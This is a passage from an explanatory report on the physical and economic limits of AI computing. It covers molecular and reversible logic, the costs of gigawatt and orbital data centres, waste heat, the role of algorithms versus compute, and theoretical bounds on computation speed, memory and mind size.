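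A molecular version could use carbon nanotubes as bars and single chemical bonds as hinges. The energy figures are based on *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017), which estimated friction from random fluctuations in simulated joints. At 100 megahertz, one joint would lose about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per operation, and a whole lock would lose about ten times as much, or roughly 1/120,000 of the Landauer limit.

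CBN Nano Technologies received a US patent on the design in 2019, but Merkle and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that working systems had yet to be made. They also designed larger versions, including one of 3D-printed parts on a pegboard. They estimate that existing methods for making microscopic machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a silicon chip 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971.

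### Would the molecular machines work?

The friction estimates are a weak point. Merkle and colleagues used figures for an isolated joint, and acknowledge that the attached bars and neighbouring joints could increase the drag. Critics of rod logic argue more fundamentally that friction and thermal noise both come from a part's contact with its surroundings, so a design with realistic noise must also have realistic losses. They argue that Drexler's loss figures are already about as low as a flawless block of diamond could achieve at that speed, and that rods that slide and collide should lose about 1,000 times more energy.

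If the critics are right, each gate would lose more than four times the Landauer limit, and the benchmark processor would perform about 8 × 10^13 operations per joule, only slightly more than the brain. Defenders reply that stiff contacts between the knobs and the housing hold the rods in place despite the noise, and that designers could make the parts bigger and slower. The critics concede that this would eventually work, but doubt that the result could compete with transistors.

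Moving parts must also stop and start in every cycle, and the clock has to recover their kinetic energy. Merkle and colleagues assume a suitable clock without designing one for molecular machines. Their figures for mass and speed imply that the moving parts of one lock carry up to 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, about 700,000 times what the lock loses to friction. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) point out in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* that even in a high vacuum, tiny vibrating cantilevers lose between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 of their energy for each radian of oscillation. If the lock lost 1/10,000 of its kinetic energy, that loss would be about 70 times the loss from friction. The published figure would then be too low, but the total loss would still be far below the Landauer limit.

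Seet and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with gates so light that their motion carries little more energy than random thermal motion. In their simulations, the energy lost per operation fell in proportion to the clock speed, as the square-root argument requires. One gate made no errors in 120,000 trials at 1.44 gigahertz, even at four times room temperature in kelvin.

Connecting the gates was harder. When one gate's output directly moved the next gate's input, a chain of two gates failed 4.6 percent of the time and a chain of three failed 12.9 percent. Each gate is slightly springy, so longer chains are looser. Switching the gates on one after another solved this, and the team simulated a working circuit that adds two bits. But this method required n + 1 separately controlled drives for a chain of n gates.

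The error tests are also far too short to establish reliability. The 120,000 successful trials cannot rule out an error rate of one in a million. At that rate, Drexler's benchmark processor, which would perform 10^15 gate operations per second, would make a billion errors per second.

Correcting errors uses energy, because the machine must erase the information about what went wrong. This is a serious problem for an idealised computer made of frictionless billiard balls. Earley quotes Bennett's calculation that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. A practical design holds each part in place with an energy barrier and accepts a small energy loss at every step. Rare errors then need not make it inefficient. If one operation in a million fails at random, the machine must in theory erase at least 0.00002 bits per operation,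 though real correction circuits would erase more.

None of these designs can be manufactured today. Seet and colleagues say that chemists cannot yet make such gates efficiently, and their simulation does not specify actual molecules. Experimenters have demonstrated a few isolated parts. In 1996, researchers at IBM Zurich used a microscope tip to slide single carbon-60 molecules along a copper surface like beads on an abacus, and another group operated a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size. By comparison, a million of Drexler's processors would need 10^12 gates, not counting memory.

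### Silicon chips that recover energy

Superconducting flux devices already use the adiabatic principle, but most work on reversible electronics has used ordinary silicon. In 1984, JASON, a scientific advisory group to the US government, recommended reversible logic for saving energy. Since then, about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. Most relied on coils outside the chip to recycle the energy.

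Michael Frank built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, later worked at Sandia National Laboratories, and is now a senior scientist at Vaire. The company's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on one piece of silicon. A resonator raises and lowers the voltage smoothly and recovers part of the energy each cycle. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

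Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports separate results for two circuits on the chip, which runs at 500 megahertz and is made with a 22-nanometre process. Vaire's "recovery factor" is the energy a conventional driver would use divided by the energy the resonator uses.

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Array of capacitors, with no logic | 1.77 | 44% |
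| Simulated prediction | 2 | 50% |

The adder's result agrees with the 30 percent reported in Science News. Vaire had earlier claimed a 50 percent saving from initial tests (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*). That figure matches the simulated prediction, but the adder is a better guide to what a processor would save. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would focus on the logic.

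Vaire wants to reach 1 gigahertz and expects the recovery factor to improve, which seems to contradict the rule that slower circuits lose less energy. The likely explanation is that a coil small enough to fit on a chip wastes a larger share of its energy at low frequencies, so the resonator and the logic are most efficient at different speeds.

A 30 percent saving is small compared with the hundredfold gap between current chips and the ceiling for conventional silicon. But Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept, and that September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* reported that further demonstrations were still needed. Vaire aims for production chips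 this decade.

The engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects mainstream use to take a long time. Cooler chips can sit closer together, which helps make up for their lower speed, but buying more of them raises the cost. By the square-root rule, cutting a data centre's power use tenfold without losing throughput would take ten times as many chips.

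## Power, heat and money: a gigawatt data centre on the ground and in orbit

Buying ten times as many chips to save power makes sense only if power is a data centre's main expense. One gigawatt is a convenient size for checking this because the largest sites have now reached it.

### One gigawatt in brains and dollars

At a sustained 10^12 operations per joule, a gigawatt supports 10^9 × 10^12 = 10^21 operations per second. That matches a million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or ten thousand at 10^17.

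*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^12 operations per joule as a round figure for AI hardware doing real work. This is reasonable for a mixture of number formats, because a Rubin data centre running at 20 percent of its peak would deliver 3.2 × 10^11 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 2.8 × 10^12 with 4-bit numbers.

The site's memory could not hold a million different minds. A gigawatt powers about 400,000 Rubin chips, which have 115,000 terabytes of memory in total. A network of 10^14 synapses needs 50 terabytes, so the site could hold about 2,300 different networks of that size, or 230 with 10^15 synapses. To use all its computing capacity, it would have to run many copies that share the same weights.

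Estimates of the capital cost of a gigawatt data centre range from $35 billion, by the brokerage Bernstein, to $60 billion, by Nvidia, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia may have based its estimate on later, more expensive chips. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates $41 billion in *Financing the AI Buildout*.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Share spent on computing hardware |
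|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | 58% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026 | $41 billion | about two-thirds |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | 68% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | – |

The hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than the building. The next table spreads Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion over assumed lifetimes of 5 and 20 years, without interest, and uses an assumed electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

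| Item | Capital cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $27.3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $13.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Electricity, 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year | – | $0.6 billion |

Electricity is about 9 percent of the $6.8 billion total. A gigawatt of computing rents for more than that, $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. At those rents, enough computing to match one brain's arithmetic costs $10,000 to $13,000 a year if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and $1 million or more, far above most salaries, if it performs 10^17.

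Large sites open in stages. Epoch AI used permits and construction progress to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater would start its first phase in March 2026 and be fully running 18 months later. It expected Meta's Hyperion to start its first phase in January 2028.

Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take longer than building it. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that access to power, transmission lines and sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. But a company can build its own power plant, and Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant big enough to run a gigawatt site. That equals three or four months of rent, so a plant that lets the site open half a year earlier more than covers its construction cost. This helps explain why Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis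 and the guest in the Asterisk interview, does not expect power to hold back AI in the United States. He thinks the main constraint by 2030 will be ASML, which makes the machines that pattern the most advanced chips.

### How much computing the world has

Data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026). That is an average of 47 gigawatts, compared with about 160 gigawatts for all living human brains. The IEA forecasts that data centre consumption will nearly double from its 2025 level to 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, according to *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

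AI computing is growing much faster than that. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates for Epoch AI that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million of these chips in August 2026, and that Epoch AI expects the number to double roughly every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If both rates hold, the average chip's capacity grows only about 1.3-fold a year, and most of the growth in total capacity comes from making more chips.

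If the average chip matches an H100 and sustains 20 percent of its peak, 20 million of them perform 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That equals 4 million brains if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 40,000 if it performs 10^17.

Sharma's estimate for 2024 is 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which looks several times too high. The world had perhaps a tenth of today's capacity in 2024, and Sharma applies 2026 efficiency to 2024 power. Sharma converts the estimate to between 10^5 and 10^7 brains, but later in the paper writes that the Earth already has the equivalent of "tens of millions".

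The paper is more useful for its world-scale arithmetic. The number of brain-equivalents a society could run is

N = f × P × η ÷ C,

where P is its total power, f is the fraction it spends on computing, η is operations per joule and C is the operations per second of one brain. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts from all sources, including fuel for transport and heating. The table applies 10^12 operations per joule to several amounts of power.

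| Power used for AI | Gigawatts | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | 1 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| IEA forecast for all data centres, 2030 | 108 | 108 million | 1.1 million |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for new US sites by 2032 | 183 | 183 million | 1.8 million |
| 1 percent of humanity's energy | 200 | 200 million | 2 million |
| All of humanity's energy | 20,000 | 20 billion | 200 million |

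Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, mostly from the brain's operations per second and the share of data centres that do AI work. Sharma still concludes that physical capacity is not the binding limit, because the world's energy supply could support far more machine thinking than people now use.

That is true of the physics, but cost would limit growth sooner. At $41 billion per gigawatt, data centres using 1 percent of humanity's energy would cost $8.2 trillion. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan cites a study that found energy efficiency has improved about 1.34-fold a year, so the present 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity needs about 2.5 times as much power every year. If today's 20 million chips draw 1.5 kilowatts each with their cooling, AI now uses 30 gigawatts. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it would need all the electricity the world now generates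 in about five years, and the data centres would cost around $130 trillion, roughly the world's economic output for a year. Growth therefore has to slow well before then, unless efficiency improves much faster.

### Computing in orbit

Several companies hope to escape the limits on land and power by launching their computers into orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite the size of a small fridge with an advanced Nvidia chip on board. Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026, and the experiments will last a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). According to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*, the satellite carries four of Google's AI chips so that researchers can see how they hold up there.

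SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave it conditional permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, called Starmind. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across, each with solar panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts. Producing a gigawatt would take 4,000 of them at peak power.

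Orbit is attractive because it offers more sunlight. KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) reports Google's claim that a panel in the right orbit gets nearly eight times as much solar power as one on the ground. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would have to cover 2.9 square kilometres to produce a gigawatt. By Google's ratio, a solar farm on the ground would need about 24 square kilometres, plus batteries for the night.

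Cooling is harder in orbit than on Earth, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel of area A at temperature T, radiating from both sides, sheds

power = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and ε is the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 300 kelvin this gives 830 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs 1.2 square kilometres of panel. Because of the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller.

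| Radiator temperature | Watts per square metre of panel | Panel area for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 | 1.2 square kilometres |
| 340 K (67 °C) | 1,360 | 0.73 square kilometres |
| 386 K (113 °C) | 2,270 | 0.44 square kilometres |

Sunlight also warms the panel. If the panel faced the Sun and absorbed 15 percent of the light, it would take in about 200 watts per square metre, which would increase the area needed at 300 kelvin to 1.6 square kilometres. SpaceX's design avoids most of this by turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, but they still absorb heat radiated by the Earth.

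Each Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. To shed 250 kilowatts, the radiator would have to run at about 113 °C, which is too hot for liquid cooling of ordinary chips. At an average load of 150 kilowatts, 67 °C would be enough. The design is therefore plausible if the computers use well under the panels' peak power, in which case a gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites. However, the US Government Accountability Office listed heat and collisions as significant challenges for orbital data centres in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

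The economics depend on launch prices. An environmental group's statement to the FCC, quoted by KALW, refers to orbital data centres of 4 tonnes each. At that mass, 4,000 satellites would weigh 16,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $24 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which is around the lowest price for today's large rockets, and $3.2 billion at $200 per kilogram, the price that Google's 2025 feasibility study for Suncatcher assumed for the mid-2030s.

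The buildings and power equipment of a gigawatt data centre on the ground cost $13.7 billion. Launching the satellites would cost the same at about $860 per kilogram, not counting the price of the solar panels and radiators themselves. The largest expense, $27.3 billion for chips and other hardware, is no lower in orbit, and free sunlight saves only about $0.6 billion a year. Chips that fail in orbit also cannot be replaced. Dylan Patel does not expect GPUs in space this decade.

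Other critics object to the launches. Aaron Boley, an astronomer at the University of British Columbia, told KALW that putting a ton in orbit takes ten to thirty tons of fuel, whose exhaust could pollute the upper atmosphere. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that launches use too much energy for orbital computing to relieve the Earth of heat. Boley's objection is stronger, because even at his upper figure, burning the propellant to launch 16,000 tonnes of satellites would release only about as much energy as a gigawatt data centre uses in two months.

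SpaceX's licence requires 100,000 working satellites by November 2035 and the full million by November 2040. At peak power, 100,000 satellites would supply 25 gigawatts and a million would supply 250. SpaceX now has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit, and Amazon's satellite business has questioned whether it could ever deploy a million.

Even a complete constellation would be poorly suited to running one very large mind. With 250 kilowatts, a satellite could run about 100 Rubin chips, whose combined 29 terabytes of memory would hold little more than half of a network with 10^14 synapses. In a data centre, 100 Rubin chips can exchange more than 100 trillion bits per second with other racks, whereas each laser link on SpaceX's existing satellites carries roughly 100 to 200 billion. Orbit therefore suits trained models that fit on one satellite, with many copies answering separate requests.

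### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly every joule a computer uses on the ground ends up warming the planet, whatever the computer is made of. The Earth absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, mainly because of greenhouse gases. That is 6.9 × 10^14 watts over its surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. All human energy use equals about 3 percent of this imbalance, and the heat from data centres in 2024 equalled about 1/15,000 of it.

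Zhu and Zhu nevertheless propose AI's waste heat as a new "planetary boundary", with a countdown of 6.5 years. They estimate that the upper ocean can absorb another 1.42 × 10^23 joules before global warming reaches 1.5 °C, and divide this by the 2.19 × 10^22 joules the Earth gains each year. But that yearly gain includes all of the planet's heating, and they acknowledge that AI's direct heat is still a minor part of it, so the countdown would be about the same without data centres.

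Waste heat would become a real limit only at a much larger scale. Data centres would have to use 35 times as much energy as humanity now uses for everything before their heat matched Earth's present energy imbalance. At 10^12 operations per joule, they would then perform 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP/s, enough for 700 billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each or 7 billion at 10^17. So if the high estimate for the brain is right, waste heat would start to rival today's greenhouse warming at about one artificial brain per living person.

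Nuclear and fossil energy add all their heat to the surface, while solar panels add less because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight they collect. More efficient hardware would raise the limit in proportion, and computers in orbit would avoid it, apart from the heat of launching them.

### Why a better substrate could still lose

Suppose a machine did the work of a gigawatt site on a tenth of the power, and its buildings and power equipment also cost a tenth as much. On the annual costs above, it would save about $1.2 billion of the $6.8 billion. That saving would disappear if its hardware cost 21 percent more than silicon for the same work. Efficiency is worth more to a company that can't get a bigger grid connection, because the same gigawatt would support ten times as much computing, though the company would have to buy ten times as much hardware to use it.

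A rival could charge much less than Nvidia and still make money. Nvidia earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua, so more than half of its revenue was profit. But Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices, and it already has customers and orders placed with the factories.

Silicon will also have improved by the time a rival is ready. If its energy efficiency rises 1.34-fold a year, it will make up a tenfold lead in about eight years. Performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Heffernan, and at that rate a tenfold lead in price would last less than six years. These averages may overstate silicon's progress, because Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is at most 1.6 times that of the H100 from four years earlier. A new substrate may therefore have more time, but it would still need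 a large initial lead.

A leading chip factory costs $20 billion or more, which a company can justify only if it expects to sell enormous numbers of chips. A new substrate has no such market until it is cheap, and it cannot become cheap without large factories. Carbon nanotubes and superconducting niobium titanium nitride have an advantage over DNA or living neurons because manufacturers can work with them using much of the existing equipment.

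Software makes the problem worse. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, now the dominant approach, were at a disadvantage for decades until researchers found that chips made for video games were good at multiplying matrices. Researchers keep the network designs that run well on GPUs and drop those that don't, so few programs will be ready for a machine that is good at something else, such as sparse spikes or slow reversible steps. A designer can avoid this by building hardware for matrix multiplication, as the optical companies did, but then has to compete with GPUs at what they do best.

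Companies are investing heavily in silicon. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and should exceed $800 billion in 2026. At the 2026 rate, the five companies would spend $23 million every 15 minutes, the same amount that Snowcap raised for superconducting chips.

Whether this spending can last is less clear. The 2026 total would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which would be a larger share than the American railway, electrification or highway booms took. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the actual share at 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026,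 double the earlier level but well below the projected average.

The main index of US chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Reuters reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Nvidia's revenue had meanwhile doubled in a year. Together these suggest that demand for chips was still strong, but that investors doubted whether the buyers could earn enough from them. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders could be left with obsolete equipment, although Dylan Patel argued in his interview that an H100 was worth more than three years earlier. A long slump would slow the growth of silicon clusters, but it would probably hurt experimental substrates more, because most of them have no revenue and depend on investors.

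### How much raw computing power matters

All of this assumes that AI most needs more operations per second. But Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically guessed. A gigawatt site running at 10^21 operations per second could perform 10^26 operations in about 28 hours.

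Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That stage also uses computing power, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation. The training totals are better evidence, though they cover only one company.

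They also weaken forecasts that extrapolate from the size of training runs. Sharma starts from 3 × 10^26 operations for a leading run in 2026 and projects 3.5-fold growth a year. By 2035 one run would take 2.4 × 10^31 operations and, at today's efficiency, use about a quarter of the electricity the world now generates in a year. If better methods keep replacing extra operations, nobody will need a run that large.

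Part of what Kaplan calls algorithmic progress may be better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public text from 2019 to 2025. Newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and newer model designs and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, without new hardware. That is more than the 28-fold gain over the H100 that imec projects for its superconducting computer. The experiments went only up to 10^19 operations and used fairly easy tests, so large models may have gained more or less.

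Computing power still matters, but increasingly for research. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought help from AI itself was the most likely explanation.

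Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that speeds up progress as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Ten times as much labour, human or artificial, then speeds up progress 3.5-fold if research compute stays the same, and tenfold if compute also grows tenfold. With this correction, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on the exact equation. If research works this way, cheaper operations would be valuable even if no single model ever needed a gigawatt, because they would let researchers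 try more ideas.

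## The largest computers that physics allows

The cost of chips and the supply of power limit what a company can build this decade. Physics alone sets other limits, which apply to any machine, whatever its substrate or budget. They limit how fast a machine can compute and how much information it can store with a given amount of energy, and how far apart its parts can be.

### Limits on speed

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed an early speed limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). A computer of mass m contains at most the energy mc², where c is the speed of light. Bremermann argued that in a time t nobody can measure a signal's energy more finely than h/t, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If each distinguishable portion of energy carries one bit, the machine can process at most

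mc² ÷ h bits per second,

or 1.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram. The mass includes the power supply, and the limit is the same for serial and parallel machines.

Bremermann called this a conjecture, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that physicists have largely disputed the derivation. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains the mistake in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics does allow fast, precise measurements of energy, but it limits how quickly a system can change into a state fully distinguishable from its present one, as a bit does when it flips from 0 to 1.

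Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved a limit of this second kind. A quantum state combines energy levels E_n with probabilities p_n, and each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S(t) = Σ p_n × e^(−iE_n t/ħ),

where ħ is h/2π. The two states are fully distinguishable only when S = 0. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every level, with x = E_n t/ħ, and setting S to zero gives

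0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t ≥ πħ/2E.

A bit can flip at most 2E/πħ times per second, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. This is 6 × 10^33 flips per second for each joule. A machine that passes through a long sequence of different states can change state at most half as often. The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up.

Parallelism does not raise the limit. If N gates share the energy equally, each can work at only 1/N of the full rate, so the total rate stays the same. Lloyd estimates that each bit stored in ordinary atoms can change only about 10^15 times per second, so engineers still need many gates.

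The theorem applies to distinguishable states, so it limits computing speed only if every operation produces a new one. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017), by Stephen Jordan, describes a machine that avoids this condition. The machine starts in a quantum combination of many consecutive clock settings, which forms a broad wave. As the wave moves along the clock, the machine performs any number of gates while passing through only a few distinguishable states. The gates happen in a fixed order, although the time of each one is very uncertain. The simplest version of the clock needs about one quantum bit per gate, so a longer computation needs a larger machine. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that a real limit must also assume a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed.

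### Limits on memory

The best-known limit on memory came from a puzzle about black holes. In *The Limits of Information*, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein recalls a problem that John Wheeler posed in 1971. Someone who drops a cup of lukewarm tea into a black hole removes the tea's entropy, a measure of its disorder, from the visible universe. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has its own entropy, proportional to its surface area, and that this entropy grows by at least as much as the tea's when the tea falls in.

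For that to hold for every object, there must be a limit on how much entropy, and so how much information, an object can contain. A sphere of radius R with total energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2) bits.

By this formula, a 1.5-kilogram brain with a radius of 7 centimetres could hold 2.7 × 10^42 bits, at least 10^26 times the earlier estimates of its memory.

Physicists have proved only some versions of the Bekenstein bound. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) call the idea that it limits information in general "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a sender who can use all of space and a receiver who can measure only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but a weaker kind of quantum information called zero-bits did not, unless the sender's region and energy were also limited. This exception probably matters little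 for a computer's memory, which has to store ordinary bits or quantum bits.

| Limit | Formula | One kilogram in one litre | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second | A disputed limit on measuring energy |
| Margolus–Levitin | 2E/πħ | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | Each operation produces a fully distinguishable state |
| Bekenstein | 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 bits | The information is in ordinary or quantum bits |

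### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these ideas to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became energy available for computing, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Even if one FLOP took 10,000 of these elementary operations, the laptop would match 5 × 10^31 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 5 × 10^29 brains at 10^17 FLOP/s each.

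The computer's memory would consist of radiation at 590 million kelvin, which could store 2.1 × 10^31 bits. That is far below Bekenstein's limit but about 10^16 times the brain's estimated memory. Lloyd compares this radiation to a thermonuclear explosion. The operator would have to contain it and control its exact quantum state.

Errors would be just as serious a problem, because the laptop could remove the information about them only by radiating it from its surface. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 failed. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts of power would have to flow through it, roughly the output of the Sun.

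The calculation is good evidence that no law of physics limits computers to roughly the brain's computing power, which was one step in the headroom argument. But it is poor evidence about what anyone can build, because the limit is far too loose to constrain any machine in this comparison. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, brain-scale computation needs only about 2 × 10^-15 joules. The limit also depends only on energy, so it is exactly the same for a kilogram of DNA, silicon or glass and cannot show which substrate is better.

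Lloyd's more modest version keeps the kilogram as ordinary matter. About 10^25 atomic nuclei would each store a bit, and at 10^15 operations per bit per second, the computer could perform 10^40 operations per second. Heat would still make that rate impractical. If only one operation in a billion erased a bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit would require the kilogram to shed at least 29 gigawatts. Reading the memory would also be slow, since even 10^23 bits would take more than 3,000 years through a link that carries 10^12 bits per second.

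A kilogram of matter squeezed into a black hole could in theory compute as fast as the laptop, with 3.8 × 10^16 bits of memory. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) explains why programming one may be impossible. Fewer than roughly one operation in 10^15 could fail, because the black hole would have nowhere to put the information about more errors than that. Reading the answer would require unscrambling the radiation it gives off. By the paper's formula, a one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate within 10^-16 seconds.

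Even the fastest possible parallel computer could not solve some problems by trying every answer, and the same was true of Adleman's DNA computer. Bremermann calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process at most about 10^93 bits, while chess has around 10^120 possible sequences of moves. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, put the maximum for the whole universe so far at 10^120 operations.

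### How large one mind can be

A larger machine can have more energy and memory, but its parts take longer to exchange signals. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this delay with the ratio

S = L ÷ (v × t),

where L is the machine's width, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time one basic step takes. For a brain, S is about 1, because a signal crosses its 10 centimetres in about one step of a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that wide could work at the brain's pace with the same ratio.

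This standard may be stricter than a mind needs. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds. A mind running at human speed could therefore be about 30,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays slowed it down. Doubling the mind's speed halves both widths.

| Speed compared with a brain | Width if a signal must cross in one step | Width if it must cross in one "moment" of thought |
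|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 kilometres | 30,000 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 300 metres | 30 kilometres |
| 1 million | 30 centimetres | 30 metres |
| 1 billion | 0.3 millimetres | 3 centimetres |

A brain-sized machine could run about 3 million times faster than a brain before delays from the speed of light became as noticeable as nerve delays are now. A larger machine would have to run more slowly or have looser connections between its parts.

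There is no exact width at which one mind becomes many. Brains already manage delay by using fast, local systems for most perception and movement, and slower systems when necessary. People experience themselves as one mind despite these delays. Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could add more levels, with the highest ones working very slowly.

But the parts would do more and more thinking between messages. If a mind a million times faster than a human one were spread around the Earth, a signal to the far side would take 67 milliseconds, which the mind would experience as about 18 hours. Its distant parts could share conclusions but could not work together on a passing thought, so for most purposes they would be separate minds.

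### Heat in a large machine

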